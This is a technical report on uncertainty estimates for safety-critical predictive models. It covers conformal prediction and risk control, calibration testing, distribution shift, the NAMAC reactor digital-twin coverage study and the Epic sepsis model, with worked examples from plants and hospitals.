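Coverage is an average over cases, so prediction sets with 99% coverage can fail mostly in the cases that matter most. Suppose scale has built up inside the furnace tube during 2% of the hours, and the network learned mainly from clean tubes.

| | Hours | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tube | 9,800 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Scaled tube | 200 | 90 | 55% |
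| All hours | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

The 99% guarantee holds, but 90 of the 100 misses happen while the tube is scaled. During those hours, the range that the operator sees labeled "99%" contains the true value only slightly more than half the time.

Ideally, coverage would be 99% for every possible set of sensor readings. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no method can guarantee this from a finite sample. The exact readings of a given hour may never recur, so without further assumptions there is no data to calibrate against. Weaker conditional guarantees are possible, but they need more data.

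The operators can calibrate each group separately. For 99% coverage with a scaled tube, they need at least 99 records from scaled tubes. Scaled tubes account for 2% of all hours, so random collection would take about 4,950 hours. For 99.9% coverage, it would take about 49,950 hours, or almost six years. In general, a group that makes up a share g of all cases needs about (1/α − 1)/g records in total for coverage of 1 − α. The operators must also know which group the current hour belongs to, and they may not be able to see scale on the inside of a tube.

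A label-conditional guarantee applies separately to each true outcome instead. It could require the prediction set to include "about to fail" before 99% of real failures, without anyone having to recognise a dangerous hour in advance. But the plant would need at least 99 recorded failures. The wrapping machine's 13 usable alarms could support a guarantee of at most 13/14, or about 93%.

A third problem arises when a system uses the prediction sets to decide which cases to handle by itself. Suppose it acts alone whenever the set contains a single label, which happens half the time, and passes the rest to a person. If all the misses are in the automatic half, coverage there is 98% rather than the stated 99%, so the error rate is doubled in the cases that no person checks. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) lists several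 "selection-conditional" methods that address this problem.

### Limiting the expected loss

Coverage also treats all misses alike, whether the true temperature is 1 °C or 100 °C outside the range. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, instead limits the expected value of a loss the user chooses.

The method needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, and a loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises with λ. At the most cautious setting, the loss must be no higher than the limit α. Write R(λ) for the average loss on the n held-out cases. The user then chooses the smallest λ for which

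(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the same as adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and requiring the average loss over all n + 1 cases to be at most α. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

For example, suppose a model marks the pixels that may belong to a crack in a photograph of a turbine blade. The loss is the share of the crack's pixels that the model leaves unmarked, so B is 1. The engineers have 99 photographs and want an expected loss of at most 10%. Lowering the probability threshold for marking a pixel makes the model more cautious.

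| Mark pixels with a probability of at least | Total loss over 99 photographs | Plain average | Average with the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| 0.2 | 7.9 | 8.0% | 8.9% |

The plain average would permit a cut-off of 0.3. The corrected average does not, so of these three cut-offs the engineers use 0.2.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to images of polyps, growths on the lining of the gut that can become cancerous. They calibrated a trained network on 1,000 images, tested it on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. With a limit of 10%, the mean share of polyp pixels that the network missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee,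 which applies to the average, but staff at a hospital that calibrates only once may not expect it.

The choice of loss matters as much as the limit. A 10% loss could mean that the network marks nine tenths of every polyp, so a doctor would still notice each one, or that it misses one polyp in ten completely. A loss of 1 for each completely missed polyp and 0 otherwise would distinguish these two cases.

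A larger possible loss also requires a larger calibration set. Suppose a breakdown costs $10 million and the compressor's operators want breakdowns to cost at most $1,000 an hour on average. Even if the held-out record contains no losses, the formula requires 10,000,000 / (n + 1) to be at most 1,000, so the operators need at least 9,999 hours of records, which is more than a year.

The operators could not simply add the cost of shutdowns to this loss, because a more cautious threshold prevents breakdowns but causes more shutdowns, so the total can rise with λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise with λ, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever error limit is chosen. One fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this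 with making the same adjustment to the average loss, which inflates the losses less but guarantees the limit only as the amount of data grows to infinity.

Neither repair would help here, because the most cautious setting always shuts the compressor down at a cost of $50,000, and the adjusted loss could never fall below that figure. It makes more sense to limit the breakdown loss alone and then, among the settings that meet the limit, pick the one with the fewest shutdowns.

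### From prediction sets to actions

A prediction set does not by itself determine what a doctor or operator should do. Kiyani and colleagues study a decision-maker who wants each action to come with a minimum utility, or benefit, that it will reach in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. The decision-maker wants this minimum to be as high as possible on average.

They tested their method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions, using these utilities:

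| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Their decision rule picks the action whose lowest utility over the prediction set is highest. If the set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the lowest utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for more tests, so the doctor orders more tests. If the set contains only "normal", the doctor does nothing.

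Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker knows only the prediction set and its coverage, and α is below 0.5, no rule has a better worst case than this one over the data distributions that fit that coverage. They also prove that a decision-maker with this goal loses nothing by using prediction sets, because the best possible policy is always equivalent to applying the rule to a suitably designed set. Someone who minimises expected loss needs calibrated probabilities instead.

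The Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) algorithm builds the prediction sets from the model's probabilities and the table of utilities, then adjusts a single parameter on held-out cases until coverage reaches 1 − α. The guarantee assumes exchangeability and holds for any model, but a better model raises the minimum utility that RAC can promise.

In the X-ray test, the comparison policy chose the action with the highest expected utility under a calibrated model. It had the best average utility but took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α = 0.02, RAC cut that share to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

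The utilities explain part of this difference. In the table, needless tests for a healthy patient lower the utility by 6 points, and failing to test a patient with COVID-19 lowers it by only 8. With those figures, doing nothing has the higher expected utility even at a 40% chance of COVID-19. A hospital that considered a missed infection much worse could enter a larger loss, and the expected-utility policy would then also order more tests. RAC protects against such understated losses, but correcting the table is more direct.

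RAC can also be less cautious than a policy based on expected loss. Suppose the compressor has a 1% chance of failure and α is 5%. A prediction set containing only "sound" has a 99% chance of being right, so the rule could keep the compressor running at an expected loss of $100,000, twice the cost of a shutdown. RAC's goal doesn't account for how bad the outcomes outside the set are, so α has to be smaller than the probability of any disaster the decision-maker wants to avoid.

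Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that an average guarantee may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but unsafe whenever it recommends surgery, because safer decisions elsewhere offset the failures. They strengthen the guarantee by requiring coverage of at least 1 − α among the cases that receive each action.

This is harder than calibrating fixed groups because the prediction sets determine which patients receive which action, so changing the sets also changes the groups. Zhu and colleagues give each action its own threshold and fit all the thresholds jointly, using the loss from quantile regression. Their guarantee assumes exchangeability and a finite list of actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a continuous command such as a valve position.

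They repeated the X-ray test with α = 0.05, and only their method reached the required coverage for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the test images, while the competing methods never chose it. Its average promised minimum was slightly below RAC's. The average set grew from 3.252 to 3.373 labels out of four, which hardly narrows the diagnosis. The sets are this large because each one lists all the conditions under which the chosen action still reaches its promised minimum, and more tests are reasonably useful for all four.

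For rarely chosen actions, the method may be much more cautious than necessary. Zhu and colleagues show that, under slightly stronger assumptions, an action's coverage exceeds the target by at most

number of actions / ((n + 1) × probability of choosing the action)

With four actions, 2,000 calibration cases and an action chosen 2.72% of the time, the excess is about 7 percentage points. The upper limit for a 95% target is therefore above 100%, which makes it uninformative. Reducing the excess to one percentage point would take about 14,700 calibration cases.

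### Existing policies and sets of safe decisions

Hospitals and plants often have a policy that staff know or a regulator has approved. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to such a policy that keeps the probability of a loss of at least c no higher than ε. The user chooses c, the loss that counts as serious, and ε, the largest acceptable probability.

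For each case, a model estimates how much the probability of a serious loss would fall if the system switched from the usual action to a fallback action. The system switches only if the estimated reduction reaches a threshold. Held-out data determine the threshold, which is the highest one for which

(number of serious losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 499 held-out cases and a limit of 2%, for example, the corrected policy may cause at most nine serious losses among them.

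If the fallback can never cause a serious loss, exchangeability is enough to guarantee that the probability stays within ε. Otherwise, switching can sometimes make matters worse, so the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and switching must help on average at every level of the estimated reduction. Under these and some technical conditions, the probability can still exceed ε, but only by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n.

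Joshi and colleagues used the same X-rays and utilities, with RAC as the existing policy, and defined the loss as 10 minus the utility. If a loss of 7 or more counts as serious, ordering more tests is a safe fallback because its loss never exceeds 6. The existing policy caused serious losses in 4% of cases. Switching 6% of the cases to more tests reduced the rate of serious losses to 2% and raised the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63. Ordering more tests for every case would have avoided all serious losses but raised the average loss to 3.42.

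They then lowered the threshold for a serious loss to 4, which left no completely safe action. Their method reduced the rate of serious losses from 18% to the 10% limit by switching 9% of cases. Choosing cases at random would have required switching 22%.

A hazard analysis is needed to determine whether a plant has a safe fallback. Shutting down the compressor would not be a safe fallback if the shutdown could start a fire in the unit that the compressor cools.

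Other systems choose from a continuous range of actions. A car's planner, for example, may weigh comfort and travel time over many possible speeds and must identify which of them are safe. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) construct a set of decisions that are all safe with probability at least 1 − α. The planner can then choose from this set by any criterion.

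Suppose a model predicts that speeds up to 50 km/h are safe. For each of 99 recorded situations, the engineers calculate the smallest reduction in the predicted limit that would have made every allowed speed safe. If the 90th smallest of these reductions is 8 km/h, they allow speeds up to 42 km/h, and the chance that all of them are safe is at least 90%. The proof is the same ranking argument as before.

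The usual alternative is to construct a prediction set for the unknown quantity, such as a pedestrian's future position, and allow only decisions that are safe for every position in it. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because large prediction errors widen the margins even when they are harmless, as when a pedestrian unexpectedly turns away from the road. The method of Bao and colleagues counts only errors that would have made an allowed decision unsafe.

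In a simulated collision-avoidance test, a vehicle had to keep a minimum distance from an obstacle at each of ten time steps. The usual method never found a manoeuvre it could allow. The new method often did, but sometimes it too returned an empty set. An empty set meets the guarantee because it contains no unsafe decision, but the vehicle still has to do something, and the guarantee does not cover that action.

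They also tested the method on 3,205 photographs of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic equipment. An object detector proposed up to 100 boxes per photograph, and the system had to keep enough of them that at least one box of the right type covered at least 60% of a given object. With a target of 90%, the new method succeeded for 90.0% of objects and kept 12.41 boxes on average. A more conservative calibration succeeded for 95.2% and kept 82.79. The shorter list is much more practical but misses about twice as many objects. Objects in the same photograph share its lighting and viewpoint, so the assumption of exchangeability is questionable when each object is treated as a separate case.

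The guarantee holds only if the engineers decide how the set shrinks before they calibrate it. If they also use the calibration records to search for the family of sets with the lowest loss, the true safety level can fall below 1 − α. Bao and colleagues bound this shortfall and note that using separate records for the search and the calibration removes it.

### Average guarantees and rare catastrophes

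The main attraction of these methods is that nobody has to trust the model. An assessor who knows nothing about the network can sort the scores and check how the plant chose the held-out cases. Calibrating on these cases can also expose errors that the model's own uncertainty estimate misses. For example, all five furnace networks learned a 40 °C bias from a faulty thermocouple, and calibrating them against 99 readings from a sound one would widen their margins to roughly 40 °C or more.

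The objection is that a guarantee on the average is too weak when the error to avoid is rare and catastrophic. If at most 1% of cases are failures, a prediction set that always contains only "sound" meets a 99% guarantee but misses every failure, like the generator model that never predicted one. Even when misses are not concentrated in the failures, 99.9% coverage for each hourly prediction means about nine misses a year.

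Raising the reliability target helps only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues show that, when uncertainty affects only the loss from a decision, extra reliability carries a larger penalty where error scores are sparser. Scores are usually sparsest among the largest errors, so a small increase in the target near 100% can require a much wider margin.

A label-conditional guarantee would answer the objection if enough data existed. The gas turbine's shutdown function may fail in at most 0.002 of demands. To guarantee this by conformal calibration alone, engineers would need at least 499 recorded flashbacks. At one flashback every 10 years, a single turbine would take 4,990 years to produce them. Pooling the records of 500 turbines would reduce this to about 10 years, and a test rig could produce flashbacks on purpose. In both cases, engineers would have to argue that those flashbacks are exchangeable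 with the next one in this turbine, which requires the engineering knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objection is therefore decisive for the automatic shutdown trigger but not for the maintenance adviser. The adviser makes frequent predictions, its false alarms cost thousands of dollars, and inspections can soon supply hundreds of outcomes for calibration. For the trigger, conformal calibration can set a sensible margin in ordinary operation, but other evidence is needed to show that the trigger will catch a flashback.

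## Why uncertainty estimates fail in operation

Conformal prediction guarantees its error rates only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. A model's own uncertainty estimate similarly depends on new cases resembling its training data. Engineers can test calibration before deployment, but the tests are weakest for small probabilities, and a model that passes them can still fail when conditions change.

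### Testing calibration

A reliability diagram groups test cases by the probability the model gave them. For each group, it plots how often the event happened against the average stated probability, so a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. If the compressor fails in 30% of the hours the model rated at 20%, that point lies above the diagonal, which means the model understates the risk.

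Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in 9,000 of 10,000 hours and wrong in the other 1,000. The table compares two possible errors at a plant that has no inspections and stops the compressor above 0.5%.

| Stated probability | Actual failure rate | ECE | Cost of the error |
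|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1 percentage point | $0 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.08 percentage points | $50 million |

The harmless error has an ECE more than 12 times that of the harmful one. On a reliability diagram 10 centimetres high, the harmful error would move one point by less than a millimetre. A logarithmic axis makes this shift visible, and an engineer can also calculate the calibration error separately for probabilities near the threshold.

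Scoring rules give each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty, so exaggeration never pays. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for miscalibration. When q is 1% and p is 0.2%, it raises the expected score by only 0.6%. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Its expected value rises by about 15% in the same case, because it heavily penalises a failure that the model rated as nearly impossible. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare failures, but neither score includes the plant's costs. Both also reward a model for separating risky hours from safe ones, so the model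 with the better score can still be less well calibrated.

The usual test of prediction sets is to measure the share that contain the true outcome. The National Academies write that this share must match the stated probability in the actual scenario. The average size of the sets needs to be reported too, since a set that lists every possible outcome always contains the true one.

### Counting rare failures

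All these tests compare a stated probability with a count, and counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. If 1,000 hours are each given a 0.5% chance of failure, about 5 should end in failure if that estimate is correct, and about 10 if the true rate is twice as high.

Suppose the engineers investigate whenever they count at least 10 failures. They would investigate a correct rating about 3% of the time, and fail to investigate a rating that is half the true rate about 46% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 8 failures would reduce missed investigations to 22% but increase unnecessary ones to 13%.

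With 10,000 hours, the expected counts are 50 and 100, and a trigger of 71 keeps the probability of each kind of mistake below 0.5%. But 10,000 hours is more than a year, and the compressor would have to break down about 50 times or more, at $10 million each, to provide the evidence. For a machine like this, nobody can check the rating near the threshold by counting failures at one plant.

### Distribution shift

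Distribution shift often begins with gaps in the training data. A network that learned stop signs from clear photographs will have difficulty recognising them in snow or darkness. Simulated data can cover rare dangers but will differ from real data, since no simulator reproduces the real system exactly. Even an apparently small change can hurt performance. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the course slightly, human pilots easily outperformed it.

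Performance can also drop when the mix of cases changes, even if every kind of case is familiar. Training for low average error tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases. Suppose a scan-reading model is wrong for 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. At a university hospital where 2% of cases are rare, its error rate is about 1.4%. At a veterans' hospital where 20% are rare, it is 4.8%. A confidence figure calibrated at the university hospital would understate the error rate at the veterans' hospital by a factor of more than three.

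Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that every clinical model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements change. Models drift at different rates. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. It warns that drift may be faster in hospitals with more diverse patients or rapidly changing care, and treats the start of the pandemic separately as a period of sudden drift.

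### Novel inputs and missing events

A model can be most confident where it has no data at all. Suppose a classifier separates sound bearings from worn ones by their vibration v, in millimetres per second, and calculates the probability of wear as

1 / (1 + e^(−2(v − 5)))

The training readings run from 3 to 7. The probability is 50% at a reading of 5 and 98% at 7. It rises to 99.9999998% at 15, even though that reading is far outside the training range and may come from a loose sensor. The formula uses the distance from the boundary between the two labels but not the distance from the training data.

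Disagreement between ensemble members reveals some of these cases, because the members can extrapolate differently. But the National Academies explain that deep networks are "lazy", meaning they learn only the features their training task requires. For example, a network that tells cars from lorries by their outlines may not represent what either is made of, in which case a life-sized cardboard car would produce the same internal signals as a real one. If no ensemble member represents the material, disagreement between members can't reveal that the car is cardboard.

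Events missing from the data cause a similar problem. A record of 1,000 hours without a flashback is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 0.3% an hour. A model trained on this record will probably assign flashback a probability near zero, and that estimate will appear well calibrated when tested on the same record.

### Sensor faults and wrong labels

A faulty sensor can produce an input that looks normal. If a thermocouple sticks at 600 °C, the furnace network receives a reading that was among the most common in its training data and returns a narrow error margin. Its variance output reflects the scatter of working sensors, so it does not account for one that has stopped responding. People can also cause faulty inputs. The National Academies note that an inexperienced operator or an uncooperative patient can degrade an ultrasound scan enough to affect a model's output.

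Wrong labels are harder to notice because they affect the test data as well as the model. Suppose a plant's log omits half the compressor failures because the night shift repairs them without filing a report. A model trained on the log will estimate a 0.5% failure rate when the true rate is 1%, and a reliability diagram drawn from the same log will not show the error.

More data does not correct labelling errors that follow a pattern. *Can AI get the right answer from noisy data?* (Hutterer, 2025) describes experiments at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which Diane Oyen's team deliberately mislabelled training data. Wrong labels did more damage at the extremes of the data than in the middle, and a few were enough to create a false boundary between classes. Oyen recommends that people check the labels of unusual cases. In a plant, these cases include most of the failures, so their labels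 are the most worthwhile to check.

### Feedback

Acting on a prediction can change the data that engineers later use to judge and retrain the model. Suppose the compressor model correctly predicts a 1% chance of failure in each of 1,000 hours, and the operators shut the compressor down each time. The shutdowns prevent about ten failures, so none appear in the data. If the plant records those hours as free of failure and retrains the model on them, the new model will treat the warning signs as harmless. The operators will then run the compressor through the next 1,000 such hours and can expect about ten breakdowns.

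A hospital's risk model can seem miscalibrated because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If all of them are treated, about 20 deteriorate, so the model seems to overstate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates the model to 20% and doctors therefore stop treating these patients, the risk returns to 40%. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) suggests that this effect may be one reason there is little evidence that such models improve outcomes.

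*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls these treatments "confounding medical interventions" and uses causal inference to allow for them. Any such correction has to estimate what would have happened without the treatment, which the records cannot show directly. The plant could get direct evidence by leaving the compressor running in some high-risk hours, but each of those hours costs an expected $50,000 more than a shutdown. Inspections are a better source because they show whether the compressor was about to fail, even if the operators then stop it.

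### Detecting inputs outside the operational domain

A model's operational domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have specified that it should work and have tested it. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather. The car can check its position by satellite, but it needs a camera and a trained network to recognise fog, so the fog check has errors of its own.

Surprises can occur even inside the domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a sunny motorway. The National Academies therefore want each learned component to also have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm if the component cannot reliably process an input. These detectors are awkward to build because engineers who collect examples of something new will usually want to train the model on them, which makes the examples no longer new.

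One proposed test is to hold back some known novelties, train the detector on the rest, and measure how many of the held-back ones it detects. Repeating this with increasing numbers of training novelties gives a curve that engineers can extrapolate to estimate the error rate in use. The estimate assumes that future novelties will resemble the known ones, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

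False alarms matter too, because each one sends the case to a fallback. Suppose one input in 1,000 is outside the domain, and a detector flags 99% of these and 1% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct.

### The NAMAC data-coverage study

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) recommends actions to the operators of advanced nuclear reactors. One of its digital twins diagnoses the reactor's current state, another forecasts the effect of each available action, and a third ranks the actions. If no action meets the safety limits, or if the diagnosis and the forecast differ too much, the system can signal an emergency shutdown. An unnoticed error in the diagnosis could therefore lead to a harmful recommendation or prevent a necessary shutdown.

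Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, tested whether epistemic uncertainty can reveal when the diagnostic twin is operating outside its training data. The twin is a neural network that uses pump speeds, coolant flows and other readings to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which NAMAC cannot observe directly. The data came from simulated accidents in Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. In each accident, one of the two main coolant pumps slows down, and the other may speed up to compensate.

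Checking that each reading lies within its training range was not enough to decide whether a case was covered, because physical laws link the readings and a combination can be impossible even if every value is in range. Wang and colleagues instead counted a case as covered if the network's temperature error was below a limit. Their detector flagged a case as uncovered if the epistemic standard deviation exceeded a threshold. The detection rate is the share of large-error cases that it flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of small-error cases it flagged.

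For the first test, they trained a simple network on 42 accidents and set both limits at the 99th percentile of the training cases. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a Bayesian method that adds random noise to each training step and keeps many of the resulting sets of weights. On 13 new accidents, both methods detected 98% of the large errors. The false-alarm rate was 4.6% for dropout and 1.6% for SGLD.

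Both methods did worse than these totals in the four accidents most similar to the training data, where dropout detected none of 79 large errors and SGLD detected 57 of 161. The errors that dropout missed were all below 5 °C, so they may not have mattered. But they show that the detector responds to unfamiliar accidents and can overlook errors in familiar ones.

The second test used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings, and a more varied set of accidents, with 54 for training and 14 for evaluation. This time the limits taken from the training data worked poorly, so Wang and colleagues tuned them. They chose a new error limit of 1.5 or 2 °C, depending on the method, and then the uncertainty threshold that gave the lowest weighted total of missed errors and false alarms, with each missed error counting three times as much as a false alarm.

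| Method | Detection before tuning | False alarms before tuning | Detection after tuning | False alarms after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks that output a mean | 94% | 23% | 97% | 1.2% |
| Ensemble of ten networks that output a mean and variance | 88% | 13% | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SGLD | 88% | 16% | 97% | 18% |

The best ensemble missed only 3 of 5,805 large errors after tuning. However, Wang and colleagues tuned the limits on the same 14 accidents they used for the final results, so the 99.9% figure was not tested on independent data. The 11,578 cases are successive moments in those accidents, so they are much weaker evidence than 11,578 separate trials. Part of the improvement also comes from the looser error limit, which reclassified 2,324 of this ensemble's large errors as small.

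The choice of threshold is also debatable. Ensemble members agree closely on their training data, and the tuned threshold was far above any uncertainty seen there. Wang and colleagues advise caution with such thresholds. When they restricted the search to the range seen in training, the best ensemble missed no large errors but raised false alarms in 27% of the small-error cases. Based on these counts, the lower threshold is better if a missed error is more than about 490 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is plausible for a reactor.

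The study supports using epistemic uncertainty to warn of unfamiliar accidents of this one type. It cannot show how the detector would handle sensor faults or differences between the simulator and a real reactor, because the simulated temperatures served as the ground truth throughout.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

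In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. It covered about 38,500 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis (roughly 840) and missed about 1,700. Of its approximately 7,000 alerts, 12% were correct.

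Most of this failure was due to poor accuracy. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, and recalibration would not have changed the ranking.

The uncertainty reporting was a separate failure. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the researchers' finding that the model was also poorly calibrated. With better reporting, doctors would have known that an alert meant a 12% chance of sepsis, against 7% for the average patient, and that a patient without an alert still had a 5% chance. Those figures would have shown how little the alerts added, but the model would still have missed two thirds of the cases.

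Epic disputed Michigan's study, and some of the gap between their results may come from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis relied on an imprecise definition of sepsis from billing codes but was not wrong. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites validations of the first version with areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

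Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the second version, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own records and uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so the same threshold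 can catch very different shares of sepsis cases in different hospitals.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there.

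The alerts may have inflated the model's measured performance. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt both orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. They could not test the new model beforehand with its alerts hidden from clinicians, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

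### How far the remedies go

Recalibration is the easiest remedy. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant, and Platt scaling also adds a second constant. The National Academies note that these corrections need very little data and can be updated during operation if the true outcomes arrive quickly, as they do for a pedestrian's path. But a correction that fixes the estimates in one part of the range can make them worse in another. Dividing the compressor model's log-odds by 1.35 raises an estimate of 0.2% to the correct 1%. It also raises 0.01% to 0.11%, which is above the level at which an inspection is worth its cost. If 0.01% was right, the plant will now pay for needless inspections.

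Adaptive conformal methods adjust the prediction set as results arrive. Let α be the target miss rate and a the working miss rate that determines the width of the next range. After each prediction, the update is

new a = a + γ(α − m)

where m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Suppose the furnace operators choose α = 10% and γ = 0.005. A miss lowers a from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.05 percentage points. The changes balance when one range in ten misses.

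This works for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not, but it controls only the long-run average. If a starts at α, and α is below 50%, the average miss rate after T predictions is within

(1 − α + γ) / (γT)

of the target. After a year of hourly predictions, that is about 2 percentage points. For a target of 0.5%, the same settings would allow a miss rate of up to 2.8%, so the guarantee is too loose for rare failures. The range also widens only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss wrecks the furnace.

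Ensembles were the best at detecting doubtful cases in both the NAMAC study and Doku's test on later film ratings. These results do not show that the ensembles' probabilities stay calibrated after conditions change.

Only retraining can add knowledge that the model lacks. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, who worked on the National Academies' report, calls for an "outer loop" that detects novelties, collects data on them, and retrains and revalidates the system. The second sepsis model shows that rebuilding can improve accuracy considerably. But Epic changed the type of model, the labels and the local training together, so the study cannot show how much the retraining contributed. Large differences between hospitals remained, and most alerts were still false.

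All of these remedies are easiest to apply to a single number or label. Many safety-critical systems predict something more complicated, such as the shape of a tumour or the paths of all the vehicles around a car. The National Academies find no general method for representing or calibrating the uncertainty of such predictions, and describe current practice as ad hoc. A common shortcut is a multidimensional bell curve, which often fits badly. If a car ahead will turn either left or right, the curve is centred straight ahead, where the car will not go. Calibrating each part separately is not enough either. If a system predicts the paths of ten pedestrians with 99% coverage each and the errors are independent, all ten predictions are right only about 90% of the time.

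## Safeguards between a prediction and a control action

When a model's output becomes a command, people may not have time to notice that the model's uncertainty estimate is wrong. Engineers therefore put checks between the prediction and the equipment. Some checks use the model's own uncertainty estimate, and others work even if the model is badly wrong.

### One control cycle

Suppose a learned controller now sets the burners of the furnace whose steel tube weakens above 650 °C. Each control cycle has six steps:

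1. Software combines the sensor readings into a state estimate, such as a tube temperature of 590 °C.
2. The learned controller proposes a burner setting and predicts the temperature that will result.
3. An uncertainty check compares the spread of the prediction with an agreed limit.
4. A safety check tests whether the setting would keep the furnace within its physical limits.
5. The control system sends the approved setting to the fuel valve as a command.
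6. The sensors record the effect, which becomes the starting point of the next cycle.

Uncertainty can be lost between any two of these steps. If a state estimate of 590 °C has a standard deviation of 10 °C but the software passes on only the estimate, the controller treats 590 °C as exact and may report a standard deviation of 4.2 °C for its prediction. If the error in the estimate carries through in full, the correct standard deviation is √(10² + 4.2²), or about 10.8 °C.

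The command that reaches the equipment can also differ from the proposal. If a fuel valve opens more slowly than commanded, the model has predicted the effect of a command that the furnace never received. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained their tokamak models on the coil voltages that remained after applying the power supplies' limits to the requested voltages. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) found that the heating a plasma received could differ considerably from what they had requested, so they updated their model with the measured values.

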